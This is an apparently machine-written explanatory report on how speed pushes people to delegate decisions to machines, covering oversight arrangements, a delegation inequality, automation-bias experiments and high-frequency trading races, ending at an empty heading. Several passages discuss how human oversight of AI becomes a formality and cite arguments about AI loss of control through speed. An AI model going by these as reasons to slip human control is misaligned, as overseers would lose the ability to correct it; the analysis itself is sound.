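# How much speed matters in uses of AI, and whether it leads people to hand over decisions

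## What speed and autonomy mean here

Automation often lets an activity run faster than any person could run it, and sometimes that speed is why people stop making the decisions themselves. How much they hand over varies. A trading program buys and sells shares on an exchange without anyone approving the individual orders. A missile-defence system on a warship can identify an incoming missile and fire at it while an operator watches, able to stop the system. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software over many steps, can produce a change in minutes, but a programmer often has to read it before it is added to the software. A medical adviser, such as a program that reads scans, can have its answer ready before the doctor has opened the file, but the doctor still decides. All of these systems work faster than people, so that alone doesn't explain why people have handed over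 share orders but not diagnoses.

Speed clearly matters in trading. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, lists high-frequency trading and automated cyber defence among the tasks where human involvement would make the outcome worse, because people react too slowly. At the far end of his scale, a senior clinician talks through irreversible options with a cancer patient and the family. Jadad would keep AI out of that conversation altogether, and making it faster would help nobody.

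Software is a less clear-cut case, because an organisation can want speed very much and still keep a human approval step. In guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026, Pentagon officials call AI assistance a "significant force multiplier" for speed and quality. They also require a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a security- or safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

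### Latency, throughput and turnaround

Part of the difficulty is that "fast" covers several different things.

Latency is the time between an event and the response to it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, give the example of a thermostat that takes several hours to register a change in temperature. By the time the heating comes on the room is cold, and a bigger boiler would not have helped. They divide the work of any such control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. Each of those takes time, and a rule that a person must approve the action adds a further delay, while the person notices the request, understands it and answers. If the response is worthless after some deadline D, approval is possible only when

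$$t_{\text{sense}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{person}} + t_{\text{act}} \le D$$

Once the machine takes little time, making it faster has almost no effect on whether a person can take part. That then depends mainly on how long the person needs and how soon the deadline is.

Throughput is the number of decisions or tasks completed in a given time. Chin and colleagues describe an organisation that can handle one freedom-of-information request but cannot answer them all within the legal time limit when 1,000 arrive together. Suppose each request takes a clerk ten minutes (an invented figure). One clerk would then need about 21 eight-hour days to answer all 1,000, and 21 clerks would need about one day. Hiring more clerks costs money and raises throughput, but it does not reduce latency, because each request still takes ten minutes.

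Turnaround is the calendar time from the start of a whole project to its finish. For a patient who needs an operation, it runs from referral through appointments and tests to a free operating theatre. A surgeon who operated twice as fast might take only an hour off the wait. Chin and colleagues mention surgery that comes too late to work because of delays in the health system.

Latency, throughput and turnaround give people different reasons to leave a process. With latency, there may be no time to ask anyone. With throughput, there is time to ask about any one case, but there are far too many cases to ask about them all. Turnaround suffers because a project stops at each approval, often for much longer than the approval itself takes. A two-minute signature can take a week to get. The remedies differ too. A manager can speed up turnaround by answering messages sooner, but that doesn't help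 against an incoming missile, when there may be no time to send a message.

Missile defence combines two of the problems. A single missile leaves only moments to respond, and Chin and colleagues point out that a system able to shoot down any one missile may fail against 1,000 at once. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on autonomous weapons, covers both problems in the phrase "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack sends more weapons than the defence can handle.

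Machines can also create more work than the people they are supposed to help can handle. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Making the tool faster would not have made its alerts more accurate.

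The value of speed is best measured by the speed advantage, which is the gain from acting sooner than a person or a rival could. A machine can be a million times faster than its owner and still have no speed advantage. For example, a thermostat that responds within a microsecond keeps a room no warmer than one that responds within a second.

### How long people take

*Physiological Time*, a University of Washington lecture slide, gives students round figures of tenths to hundredths of a second for human perception and reaction, and millionths of a second for a computer. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Allen Newell set out a more careful scale, which sorts human activity by duration into biological, cognitive, rational and social bands. *Spanning seven orders of magnitude* (2002) uses those bands to connect laboratory effects of tens of milliseconds with learning that takes tens of hours.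 *Looking Back to the Future* (MacKenzie, 2026) divides the scale into steps, each about ten times longer than the one below, and adds a historical band at the top.

| What a person does | Rough time | Nearest entry on Newell's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex or simple reaction | around a tenth of a second | deliberate act, 100 milliseconds |
| Practised response | 1 to 10 seconds | operation, unit task |
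| Considered choice | minutes to hours | task (rational band) |
| Committee decision | days to months | social band |

Newell's scale doesn't include reflexes or committees, so this report places them by judgement. The figure for a reflex is probably right to within a factor of a few. A hundredth of a second looks too short for a whole response, since that is how long a neural circuit takes on Newell's scale. The figure for a committee is less certain, because three people already in a room can vote in a minute. A committee takes weeks when it has to circulate papers and find a date.

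Even so, the table is enough to sort many cases. If a response is needed within a hundredth of a second, nobody can approve it first. Response times of around ten seconds are awkward because a trained operator can recognise a familiar situation and press a button, but has little time to judge whether the action is a good idea. Ten minutes is enough for one person to think, though a committee would normally want days.

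### Approval and scope

"Autonomy" is the usual word for a machine acting alone, but people use it loosely. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* criticizes the loose use of "autonomous weapons", a term that different groups define in competing ways. "Delegation" is easier to define. It means letting a machine act without a person approving the action first. To describe a case of delegation, one has to know what the person is doing in the meantime and how much the machine is allowed to do.

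With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person watches the machine act and can stop it. In a third arrangement, the person sets the machine going and is then absent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls one version of this arrangement "over the loop", in which people set the objectives and later review overall performance. It also describes the drawbacks of each arrangement. Approval is the strongest control but the slowest, and it degenerates into rubber-stamping when there are too many actions to review. Watching depends on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing overall performance works at any volume, but harm to an individual is discovered late.

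Writers use these terms inconsistently. Jadad describes humans as "in the loop" even when they only supervise and handle exceptions. Narayanan and Kapoor reserve the phrase for systems in which a person reviews and approves every decision, which they consider one extreme among many forms of oversight. Their stricter usage is more helpful because approving an action and watching it happen take very different amounts of a person's time.

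It also matters what counts as one action. The Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, and Just Security matches this roughly to a human in the loop. Yet the category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on the target by themselves after launch. The operator approves the target and none of the steering. (These definitions may change: a White House memorandum of 2026 told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.)

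The department's version of a human on the loop is the operator-supervised weapon, whose operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, deciding and intervening, as when a radiologist spots a wrong output from a diagnostic system and overrides it. The department's condition is demanding because a person on the loop has to complete all three steps between the machine's mistake and the damage. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a security guard passes a certain door every three minutes, which leaves an intruder two and a half minutes to force it. Similarly, someone supervising a fast trading program can switch it off, but not in time to stop any particular trade. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) argues more generally that when a machine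 processes information and acts much faster than its human controller, the mismatch can erode effective control.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that human approval is largely a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome. An organisation chart with a person's name beside every decision is therefore weak evidence that people control those decisions.

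Scope is the range of actions, sums or targets within which the machine may act without approval. Jadad uses a similar term, "bounded mandate", for the specific decision, task or function to which an arrangement between people and machines applies. The Department of Defense directive, for example, requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions, or else to break off or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must normally approve autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this approval supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed vessel against the time-critical and saturation attacks mentioned above, provided that they select only equipment as targets, not people. This is bounded automation, the delegation of a narrow task under limits that people set beforehand.

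The thermostat shows how much the two measures can differ. It is fully automatic, since nobody approves or watches what it does, but it can only turn one boiler on and off around a temperature that someone else chose. In one of Jadad's examples, an executive committee relies on an AI system to set the logic by which a company allocates its capital, and steps in mainly in exceptional cases. People can overrule that system, but it has far more authority than the thermostat.

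A system with a narrow scope can still have large consequences. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters. According to Just Security, this arguably made it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Radar emitters are a narrow class of target, but a strike on one cannot be undone.

A machine's ability also does not determine how much people delegate to it. The American defence company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, and markets it as having an operator on the loop. But Just Security reports that in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who must still decide whether to engage each target. That role puts a human in the loop, even though the drone can work without one.

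People who accept these definitions still disagree about whether speed will reduce human control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human slowness doesn't matter in most areas, and that in the few tasks that need superhuman speed, tightly scoped tools can do the fast parts while people keep control of the whole. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, by the research group AI Impacts, sets out the opposing view that faster events leave people less and less time for real choices, until their part in what happens could become negligible.

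## When a faster decision is worth a less careful one

How much a person's slowness matters depends on what a late answer is worth. Engineers have drawn curves of this since the 1970s, starting with work on the Perimeter Acquisition Radar in North Dakota, part of an American anti-missile system called Safeguard. Radars of its type steer the beam electronically, so one antenna shares its time among many jobs, and a scheduling program picks the next one. The radar gave poor value for money, largely because of that program, according to *History of the Time/Utility Function, Utility Accrual Paradigm*. In 1975 the computer scientist E. Douglas Jensen gave each job a curve showing what finishing it would be worth at each moment, and devised a scheduler that tried to collect as much total value as possible. His team at Honeywell ran simulations that suggested a significant improvement, though the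 figures are still classified. Safeguard closed in 1976, before the radar could use the method.

Jensen, Locke and Tokuda brought the idea into the open literature in *A Time-Driven Scheduling Model for Real-Time Operating Systems* (1985). They called the curves "time/value functions", and engineers now call them time-utility functions. An ordinary deadline is the crudest example, since it shows when a job becomes late but not how much the lateness matters. Four shapes of curve cover most uses of fast machines.

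In some activities only the first to act gains anything. If two traders notice the same mispriced share, only the faster one can buy it, and the other gets nothing, whether she was late by a second or a microsecond. The opportunity keeps its full value until the fastest rival acts and is worth nothing after that, so nobody knows beforehand when it will end.

A decision can also lose its value at a fixed deadline. An interceptor has to launch in time to meet the missile, but launching with ten seconds to spare is no better than launching with two.

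More often, value falls gradually with delay. A burst pipe does more damage every hour, so a plumber who comes within one hour is worth more than one who comes within three. But the plumber's help never becomes pointless.

Finally, some decisions gain value with deliberation. A town that takes another month to choose the site of a new school may choose better. Most of that gain is a higher chance of being right, which the calculation below counts separately. V should include only the rest, such as the losing side's willingness to accept a decision after a proper hearing.

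### How much delay justifies delegation

Suppose that a correct act completed at time t is worth V(t) and that an error costs L. A machine would act at time t_m and be right with probability p_m. A person would act at the later time t_h and be right with probability p_h. On average, delegation pays if

$$p_m V(t_m) - (1-p_m)L > p_h V(t_h) - (1-p_h)L$$

In an invented example, a machine is right 90% of the time and a person 98%. A correct act gains 100 points and an error loses 500. If waiting does no harm, the machine averages 90 − 50 = 40 points per decision and the person averages 98 − 10 = 88. The machine makes only eight more mistakes per hundred decisions, but each loses so many points that its average score is less than half the person's.

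Now let the wait for the person destroy a fraction d of the value, while the machine acts early enough to lose none. The inequality then becomes

$$d > \frac{p_h-p_m}{p_h}\left(1+\frac{L}{V}\right)$$

The fraction on the right is the gap in accuracy, and the term in brackets grows with the loss from an error relative to the value of a success. With these figures, the right-hand side is 0.082 × 6, or about 0.49, so delegating is worthwhile once delay removes about 49% of the value.

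How soon the machine's decision becomes worth more than the person's depends on how value falls over time. If it drops by one percentage point a minute, this happens after about 49 minutes. With a fixed deadline, a decision keeps its full value until the deadline and then loses all of it, so delegation makes sense only if the person would miss the deadline. A person competing against rivals who react in milliseconds always misses it. Where value rises with deliberation, a less accurate machine is never the better choice, however fast it is.

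People can change L as well as V. Suppose limits on the machine's scope, such as a maximum sum per transaction, reduce the loss from each of its errors to 100, while the loss from each of the person's errors stays at 500. The machine now scores 80, and delegation is better once delay destroys more than about 8% of the value. If the limits also reduced the loss from each of the person's errors to 100, the figure would be about 16%. So good limits make it attractive to drop human approval even when delay does little harm. But limits often reduce the gains too. If the same limits cut the value of the machine's correct acts from 100 to 60, its score would fall to 44, and delegation would be better only if delay destroyed more than about 45% of the value.

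When the loss from an error is uncapped and set at 1,000, the inequality leads to the wrong choice. The machine scores 90 − 100 = −10. A person who always acted too late would score −20, because late acts earn nothing and some would still be harmful errors. The inequality therefore favors the machine, but doing nothing would score zero, which is better than either. Delegation is justified only if the machine also does better than inaction.

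| Cost of an error | Machine's score | Person's score without delay | Delegation pays once delay destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 for both | 40 | 88 | about 49% of the value |
| 100 for the machine, 500 for the person | 80 | 88 | about 8% of the value |
| 1,000 for both | −10 | 78 | never, since doing nothing is better |

Doing nothing scores zero by definition, because V measures the gain over doing nothing. For a warship under attack, that gain may be saving the whole ship, which makes V very large and can justify using even a fairly inaccurate machine.

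### Acting, asking or waiting

The test against inaction has an older form in work on office software. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to put appointments in the calendar. He and his colleagues trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it estimated for each new message the probability that the user wanted an appointment. Horvitz then assigned a value to each of four outcomes, according to whether the program acted and whether the user wanted it to. Below some threshold probability p* it is better to do nothing, and above it, to act. If doing nothing scores zero, the threshold in the notation used above is

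$$p^* = \frac{L}{V+L}$$

When V is 100 and L is 500, the threshold is 0.83, so a machine that is right 90% of the time is above it. If L is 1,000, the threshold is 0.91, and the same machine is just below it.

Horvitz also allowed the program to ask whether the user wants an appointment. Asking is usually worth a little less than simply making an appointment the user wants, but it does much less harm than making one the user doesn't want. There are therefore two probability thresholds, and the program should do nothing below the lower one, act above the upper one, and ask in between. Suppose a wanted appointment is worth 100 (V), an unwanted one does 500 of harm (L), and a needless question does 5. If stopping to ask leaves 70 of the 100, asking is best when the probability that the user wants the appointment is between about 7% and 94%. If the delay leaves only 10, asking is best only between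 about 33% and 85%. When delay loses more of the value, the program should act without approval in some of the likelier cases where it would have asked, and do nothing in some of the less likely ones.

Horvitz notes that the threshold for action is lower when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm. The threshold is higher when the user is concentrating deeply on another task, because an unwanted window is more of a nuisance.

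LookOut's estimates applied to single messages, whereas the 90% in the worked example is an average over all cases. Suppose the machine is right 99% of the time on the easy half of its cases and 81% on the hard half. With L at 500, it scores 94 on the easy cases, beating the person's 88 with no delay at all, and −14 on the hard ones. An organisation that sent only the hard cases to the person would average 91 if she were still right on 98% of them. It would need probability estimates good enough to tell the easy cases from the hard ones.

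When LookOut could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user, which reduced the harm from a wrong guess. Horvitz's team also found that users spent longer on long messages before they wanted the calendar, so offering it instantly was too early. Waiting made the offer more useful for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

LookOut's user knows whether she wants an appointment, so asking her settles the matter. In most other decisions that people might delegate, the person asked may give the wrong answer, as a doctor might about a scan or a pilot about a warning light.

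### Who should stop a takeoff

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, analyses the decision a pilot faces when an engine fails while the aircraft is accelerating down the runway. Below a speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway's length and other conditions, the pilot should stop. From V1 onwards, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. Near V1, the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to close the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Inagaki noted in a 2000 paper that wrongly abandoned takeoffs lead to overrun accidents every year.

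The correct response to an engine failure also changes at V1, from stopping to continuing the takeoff, so the right decision can become the wrong one while the pilot is still thinking. In the inequality, p_h and the value of a late decision to stop both fall as the aircraft gathers speed.

Inagaki used a probability model to compare the expected losses after an engine-failure alert during takeoff, and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should have authority throughout. Far below V1, the pilot should decide. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the circumstances. The model also allowed for leaving the pilot in charge and changing the display from "Engine failure" to "Go" or "Abort". But in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, better displays alone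 did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority between pilot and computer did.

The proof holds under the model's assumptions about hesitation, false alarms and costs. Shifting authority can also be dangerous because the pilot and the computer can work against each other. Before an Airbus crashed at Nagoya in 1994, the pilot accidentally set the computer to abandon the landing and climb. He kept trying to descend, and the computer treated his push on the controls as a disturbance and pushed back harder.

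An overloaded person is also badly placed to decide when the machine should take over. Inagaki reviews experiments by Harris and colleagues in which people gained less from switching on the automation themselves when their workload might rise abruptly. In another experiment, tired participants were less likely to switch it on even when they were supposed to.

### Advice under time pressure

In the worked example, the person was 98% accurate however little time she had, but real people become less accurate when they rush. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants were right 90.4% of the time under low time pressure and 83.7% under high pressure. If rushing lowered her accuracy from 98% to 91%, with errors costing 500, delegating would be worthwhile once delay destroyed about 7% of the value instead of 49%.

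A person in a hurry may also rely on whatever the machine recommends. If she accepts its recommendation every time, her approval delays the decision without making it more accurate, and the machine is in effect making the decision.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found clear signs that people follow poor AI recommendations more often under time pressure. In their online experiment, 316 people solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens, some of them with timers counting down on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Among participants who saw the recommendation before answering, the share who followed a wrong or second-best one rose from 41% without timers to 59% with them. Among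 those who had to answer first and could then revise, it rose from 36% to 44%, which the researchers call a marginal increase.

The people who saw the advice first also took 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76, and their accuracy score was only slightly lower, at 0.74 instead of 0.77. A manager who looked only at speed and accuracy would probably like the timers and miss that people had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, in which 159 people each worked both with and without timers, found a smaller rise, from 51% to 56%, that was not statistically significant. Participants kept hurrying after the timers were removed, which may have obscured the difference.

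Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs vanished after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system and could then change their answer. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their answer on 17.7% of trials after a two-second look and on 14.8% after a ten-second look. Part of that difference arose because first answers were wrong more often after a shorter look, which gave people more reason to switch. The researchers found that people were not significantly more likely to accept the system's errors under time pressure, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few for a good test.

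Even with help, participants were right on less than 80% of trials at every viewing time, well below the system's 92.3%. Human review made decisions slower and less accurate. With figures like these, p_h is lower than p_m, so if all errors are equally serious, the inequality favours delegation even without time pressure. However, the participants were untrained members of the public working from memory, and specialist examiners are much better at matching faces.

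*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller experiment in which 28 people trained in pathology estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, reliance rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it.

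The researchers also counted how often wrong advice overturned a correct answer, where "correct" meant placing the sample on the right side of the 25% threshold for a DNA test. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% in each case. Overturned answers were off by an average of about 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but the researchers did not test this difference because there were so few cases. Nobody made a second set of estimates without the AI, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between readings.

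*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same experiment, found that the AI's figure influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the person's own first estimate, and more under the countdown. More experienced participants relied less on the AI's figure.

But other research found that time pressure reduced reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on automation less when time was short. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and others in which people answered first and then saw advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced their reliance, presumably because keeping an answer is quicker than changing it. So it matters whether people answer before or after they see the advice, since a hurried person tends to keep whatever answer is already in front of her. There is less evidence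 that haste leads people to accept more wrong advice than that it leads them to rely on advice in general. The evidence about wrong advice comes mainly from the larger of the two puzzle experiments.

### Rare disasters and shared mistakes

V(t) is fixed in the inequality, but a rival who gets faster can bring everyone's deadline forward. The times also include carrying out the decision, so deciding faster gains little if the steps that follow are slow. This limit is known as Amdahl's law.

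A single average loss L can hide a rare disaster. Suppose one decision in 10,000 goes wrong and causes a loss of a million. That adds 100 to the average loss per decision, as much as a correct act is worth, and lowers the machine's score in the capped example from 80 to −20. A trial of 1,000 decisions would still have about a 90% chance of showing no such error. The person might cause disasters too, but works more slowly and so makes fewer decisions before someone notices the problem.

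An average also doesn't show whether errors happen independently or all at once. Suppose the machine from the first example makes 1,000 decisions, and each error costs 500. If the errors are independent, about 100 decisions will be wrong, and the machine will earn about 40,000. If instead there is a 10% chance that a single flaw makes every decision wrong, the expected total is still 40,000, but the actual result will be either a gain of 100,000 or a loss of 500,000. That loss might ruin a company that could absorb 100 separate errors.

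Human approval would help most if people and machines made different mistakes, but a wrong suggestion can lead the reviewer into the same error. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms, believing that an AI had suggested a rating for each one. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures may not apply in hospitals. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem, "false confirmation", in which wrong advice reinforces an opinion that was already wrong.

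The effect on an approval step can be large. Suppose again that a machine is wrong in 10% of cases, or 50 out of every 500. A reviewer who judged independently and was right 98% of the time would let through about one of those 50 errors. A reviewer who caught wrong suggestions only as often as the very experienced radiologists did would let through about 27.

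## High-frequency trading

High-frequency trading firms use programs that buy and sell shares, futures and other assets within fractions of a second. Most trades earn very little, so a firm makes its money by repeating them all day.

Latency arbitrage is the clearest example of what speed is worth to high-frequency traders. They profit by trading on public information before others can change their quotes.

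### One race from start to finish

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, a list of the outstanding offers to buy and sell it. Firms called market makers post offers of both kinds, known as quotes, and try to earn the spread, the small gap between their buying and selling prices. A quote stands until somebody trades on it or its owner cancels it.

Suppose a market maker in London offers 1,000 shares at 500p, and the same share then jumps to 502p on another exchange. The London quote is now stale, so anyone who buys all 1,000 shares at 500p can expect to sell them at about 502p and make £20. Several firms notice at almost the same time and send orders to buy, while the market maker sends a message to cancel. The London exchange's computer handles these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a firm's order arrives first, that firm gets all 1,000 shares and the cancellation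 is too late. The market maker avoids the loss only if the cancellation arrives before any of the orders.

These firms all saw the same price change, and none needs secret information to win. The exchange doesn't divide the shares among messages that arrive close together, so a lead of a microsecond (a millionth of a second) is enough.

This is also why firms keep investing in speed. Suppose five equally fast firms compete for races worth £50 million a year, and each wins £10 million. A firm that bought a slightly faster connection and won every race would gain another £40 million. Its four rivals would lose £10 million each, so each of them would pay up to that amount to catch up. Once they had, everyone would be back at £10 million a year, minus the cost of the new connection, and the next improvement would be just as tempting. With N firms and a total prize of Π, getting ahead is worth

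$$\Pi\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

and keeping up is worth Π/N, however small the difference in speed.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, list some of what firms have bought: microwave links between cities, cables under oceans, space beside exchanges and on their roofs, and chips with the trading program built into the hardware. About a decade before the paper, firms commonly measured the race for speed in milliseconds. By 2021 they measured it in microseconds and even nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

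### The races in London

Nobody had measured these races well before, because ordinary market data record completed trades and successful cancellations but not failed attempts, which makes a race look like a normal trade. Aquilina and colleagues used the full message traffic of the London Stock Exchange, which Britain's financial regulator had obtained under its legal powers. The data covered the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and contained about 2.2 billion messages.

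They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade on or cancel quotes for the same share at the same price, some succeeded and some failed, and the messages arrived at practically the same time. The last condition was the hardest to define. Their main test was whether the second participant could have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest firms needed at least another 29 to respond. If the second message arrived before that combined time had passed, its sender must have been responding to some earlier event. They also capped the window at 500 microseconds.

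The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Coincidence explains almost none of them, because if messages had arrived at random, two relevant ones would have arrived within 200 microseconds of each other only once or twice a day. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's but won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

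For a typical FTSE 100 share, a day's races lasted 0.043 seconds in total but accounted for about 22% of the day's trading by value. The average gain was roughly £2 per race, or about half a tick, a tick being the smallest step by which a price can move. In more than a fifth of races, the winner had lost money when the researchers valued the shares a second later, so even the fastest firms could not be sure of a profit.

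Six firms won 82% of the FTSE 100 races, and the same six sent the first losing message in 85%. Even the most successful firm won only 21% of races and lost another 18%. Slower firms mostly supplied the stale quotes. When their quotes were at stake, they tried to cancel during the race less than 8% of the time, compared with about 35% for the top six. The slower firms probably learned of the price change only after somebody had traded with them.

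Market makers recover these losses by quoting slightly worse prices to everyone. Aquilina and colleagues put total race profits at 0.42 basis points of all trading, where a basis point is a hundredth of one percent. That is about £42,000 for every £1 billion traded. To estimate how much cheaper trading would be without the races, they divided race profits by the spread that traders paid outside races. Per pound of trading outside races, the profits came to 0.53 basis points and the spread to just over 3:

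$$\frac{0.53}{3.2} \approx 17\%$$

If new market rules, such as auctions held at short intervals, ended high-frequency traders' speed races, the cost of liquidity (roughly, the cost of trading immediately) would fall by about 17%.

The races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain. At the London rate, races in share trading worldwide would have been worth $4.8 billion in 2018. Both figures depend heavily on how close together messages must be, and how many participants must be involved, to count as a race.

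| Estimate by Aquilina and colleagues | Main method | Range under other definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trading value in races | 21% | 10% to 44% |
| Cut in the cost of liquidity if races ended | 17% | 7% to 42% |
| Worldwide prize in shares, 2018 | $4.8 billion | $2.3 to $8.4 billion |

The worldwide figure is the least reliable because it assumes that other exchanges work like London's. American share trading is split among many more venues, which probably creates more chances for a quote to go stale. The estimate also leaves out futures, currencies, bonds and options.

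Other evidence suggests that a firm's profits depend on its speed relative to its rivals. Baron and co-authors, cited by Aquilina and colleagues, found in Swedish data that faster firms earned significantly more than slower ones. Firms that moved up the speed ranking after paying for a better connection to the exchange also began to do better, which makes it less likely that fast firms earned more simply because they had cleverer staff.

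### Does anyone else gain from the speed?

Headlands Tech's *Rationalizing Latency Competition in High-Frequency Trading* defends the race to trade faster. Headlands is a trading firm, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main argument is serious. A market maker who buys futures on the S&P 500 share index in Chicago will want to limit the risk by immediately selling something equivalent in New York. If a fund that tracks the index can be sold in New York for $100, the market maker can offer $99.99 in Chicago. If the order takes a long time to reach New York, the price there may have dropped by the time it arrives, so the market maker offers only $99.98. Slower connections therefore mean worse prices for everyone.

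Headlands Tech compares a quote to an option, a contract that gives someone else the right to trade at a fixed price. In the standard formula for pricing options, the cost of that right grows with the square root of how long it lasts, so halving the market maker's delay would cut this part of its costs by about 30%.

But 30% of a very small cost is not much. For a share whose price typically varies by 20% over a year, the same formula implies a typical movement of less than a hundredth of a basis point in 100 microseconds, while the spread in London was about 3 basis points. Headlands Tech answers that prices don't move smoothly over such short periods, and that many changes can arrive in a burst. That is true, and it makes the risk larger than the formula implies. However, quotes also go stale during those bursts, and fast firms race to trade against them, so the speed that protects a market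 maker also lets firms take advantage of slower ones.

The historical evidence is also mixed. Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading made markets much cheaper to use, but most of that fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. Headlands Tech cites a Bank of Canada study in which existing firms narrowed their spreads by about 0.8 basis points when new high-frequency firms entered the market. This is good evidence that competition between market makers helps, but it doesn't show that the last few microseconds of speed did.

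Headlands Tech also says that the winner doesn't take everything, because firms specialise in different markets and signals, and some exchanges add random delays so that several firms can make money. The London results partly support this, since six firms shared most of the wins. Headlands Tech puts the whole industry's revenue below $30 billion in most years. If that is right, races over shares probably account for a minority of its revenue, although the two estimates cover different markets.

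*Too Fast Too Furious*, by Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues, describes a small 2011 experiment at the University of Bristol in which people traded alongside faster programs. Each of the seven sessions had six students and six trading programs in an artificial market. The programs became active every ten seconds in four sessions and every tenth of a second in the other three. They earned about the same share of their theoretically available profit at either speed. The students earned 96.3% of theirs against the slow programs and 90.6% against the fast ones, which lowered the figure for the whole market from 96.0% to 93.6%.

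Cartlidge and colleagues suspect that the fast programs either confused the students or came and went too quickly for the students to take them into account. The result is suggestive at best, because there were 42 participants and none were professional traders. It also has limited relevance to a market in which programs mostly trade with each other. The researchers expected efficiency to rise again if programs made, say, 90% of the trades.

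### What traders handed over

*Monsters in the deep* (Hall, 2024) recalls how people used to compete to trade on news. Hall, a former trader who sat on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, would prepare several possible trades before the release of American employment figures, then rush to send the one that fitted the news. He says no sensible person now believes they can reliably make money that way. Programs outcompeted people, investors moved their money to whoever was winning, and people stopped trading this way. Firms didn't have to decide on principle that programs should trade on the news.

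A typical human reaction takes about 200 milliseconds, roughly 2,500 times as long as the average London race, which lasted 79 microseconds. A supervisor can only stop the program from sending more orders.

The program decides whether to trade, at what price and in what quantity, and when to cancel an order. People choose the strategy, the markets it trades in and the amount of money it may risk, and they can change all of these overnight. They delegate a large number of decisions, because a firm may send millions of messages a day without anyone approving them. But the scope of those decisions is narrow, since a program that buys stale quotes can't decide to lend money to a company or open an office.

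Several kinds of control narrow what trading systems can do on their own. One is the pre-trade limit, an automatic check on each order before it reaches the market. It rejects orders that are too large, too far from the current price, or likely to take the firm's total position past a set amount. The check can run at machine speed because people set the limits in advance. It still adds a small delay, which gives firms a reason to keep it as simple as possible.

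A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. A person or another program can trigger it. When a person has to do so, the damage depends on how fast the trading program is losing money and how long the person takes to notice, understand and act. With a circuit breaker, the exchange stops trading for everyone after prices have moved by a set amount, for anything from a few seconds to the rest of the day.

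### The flash crash and Knight Capital

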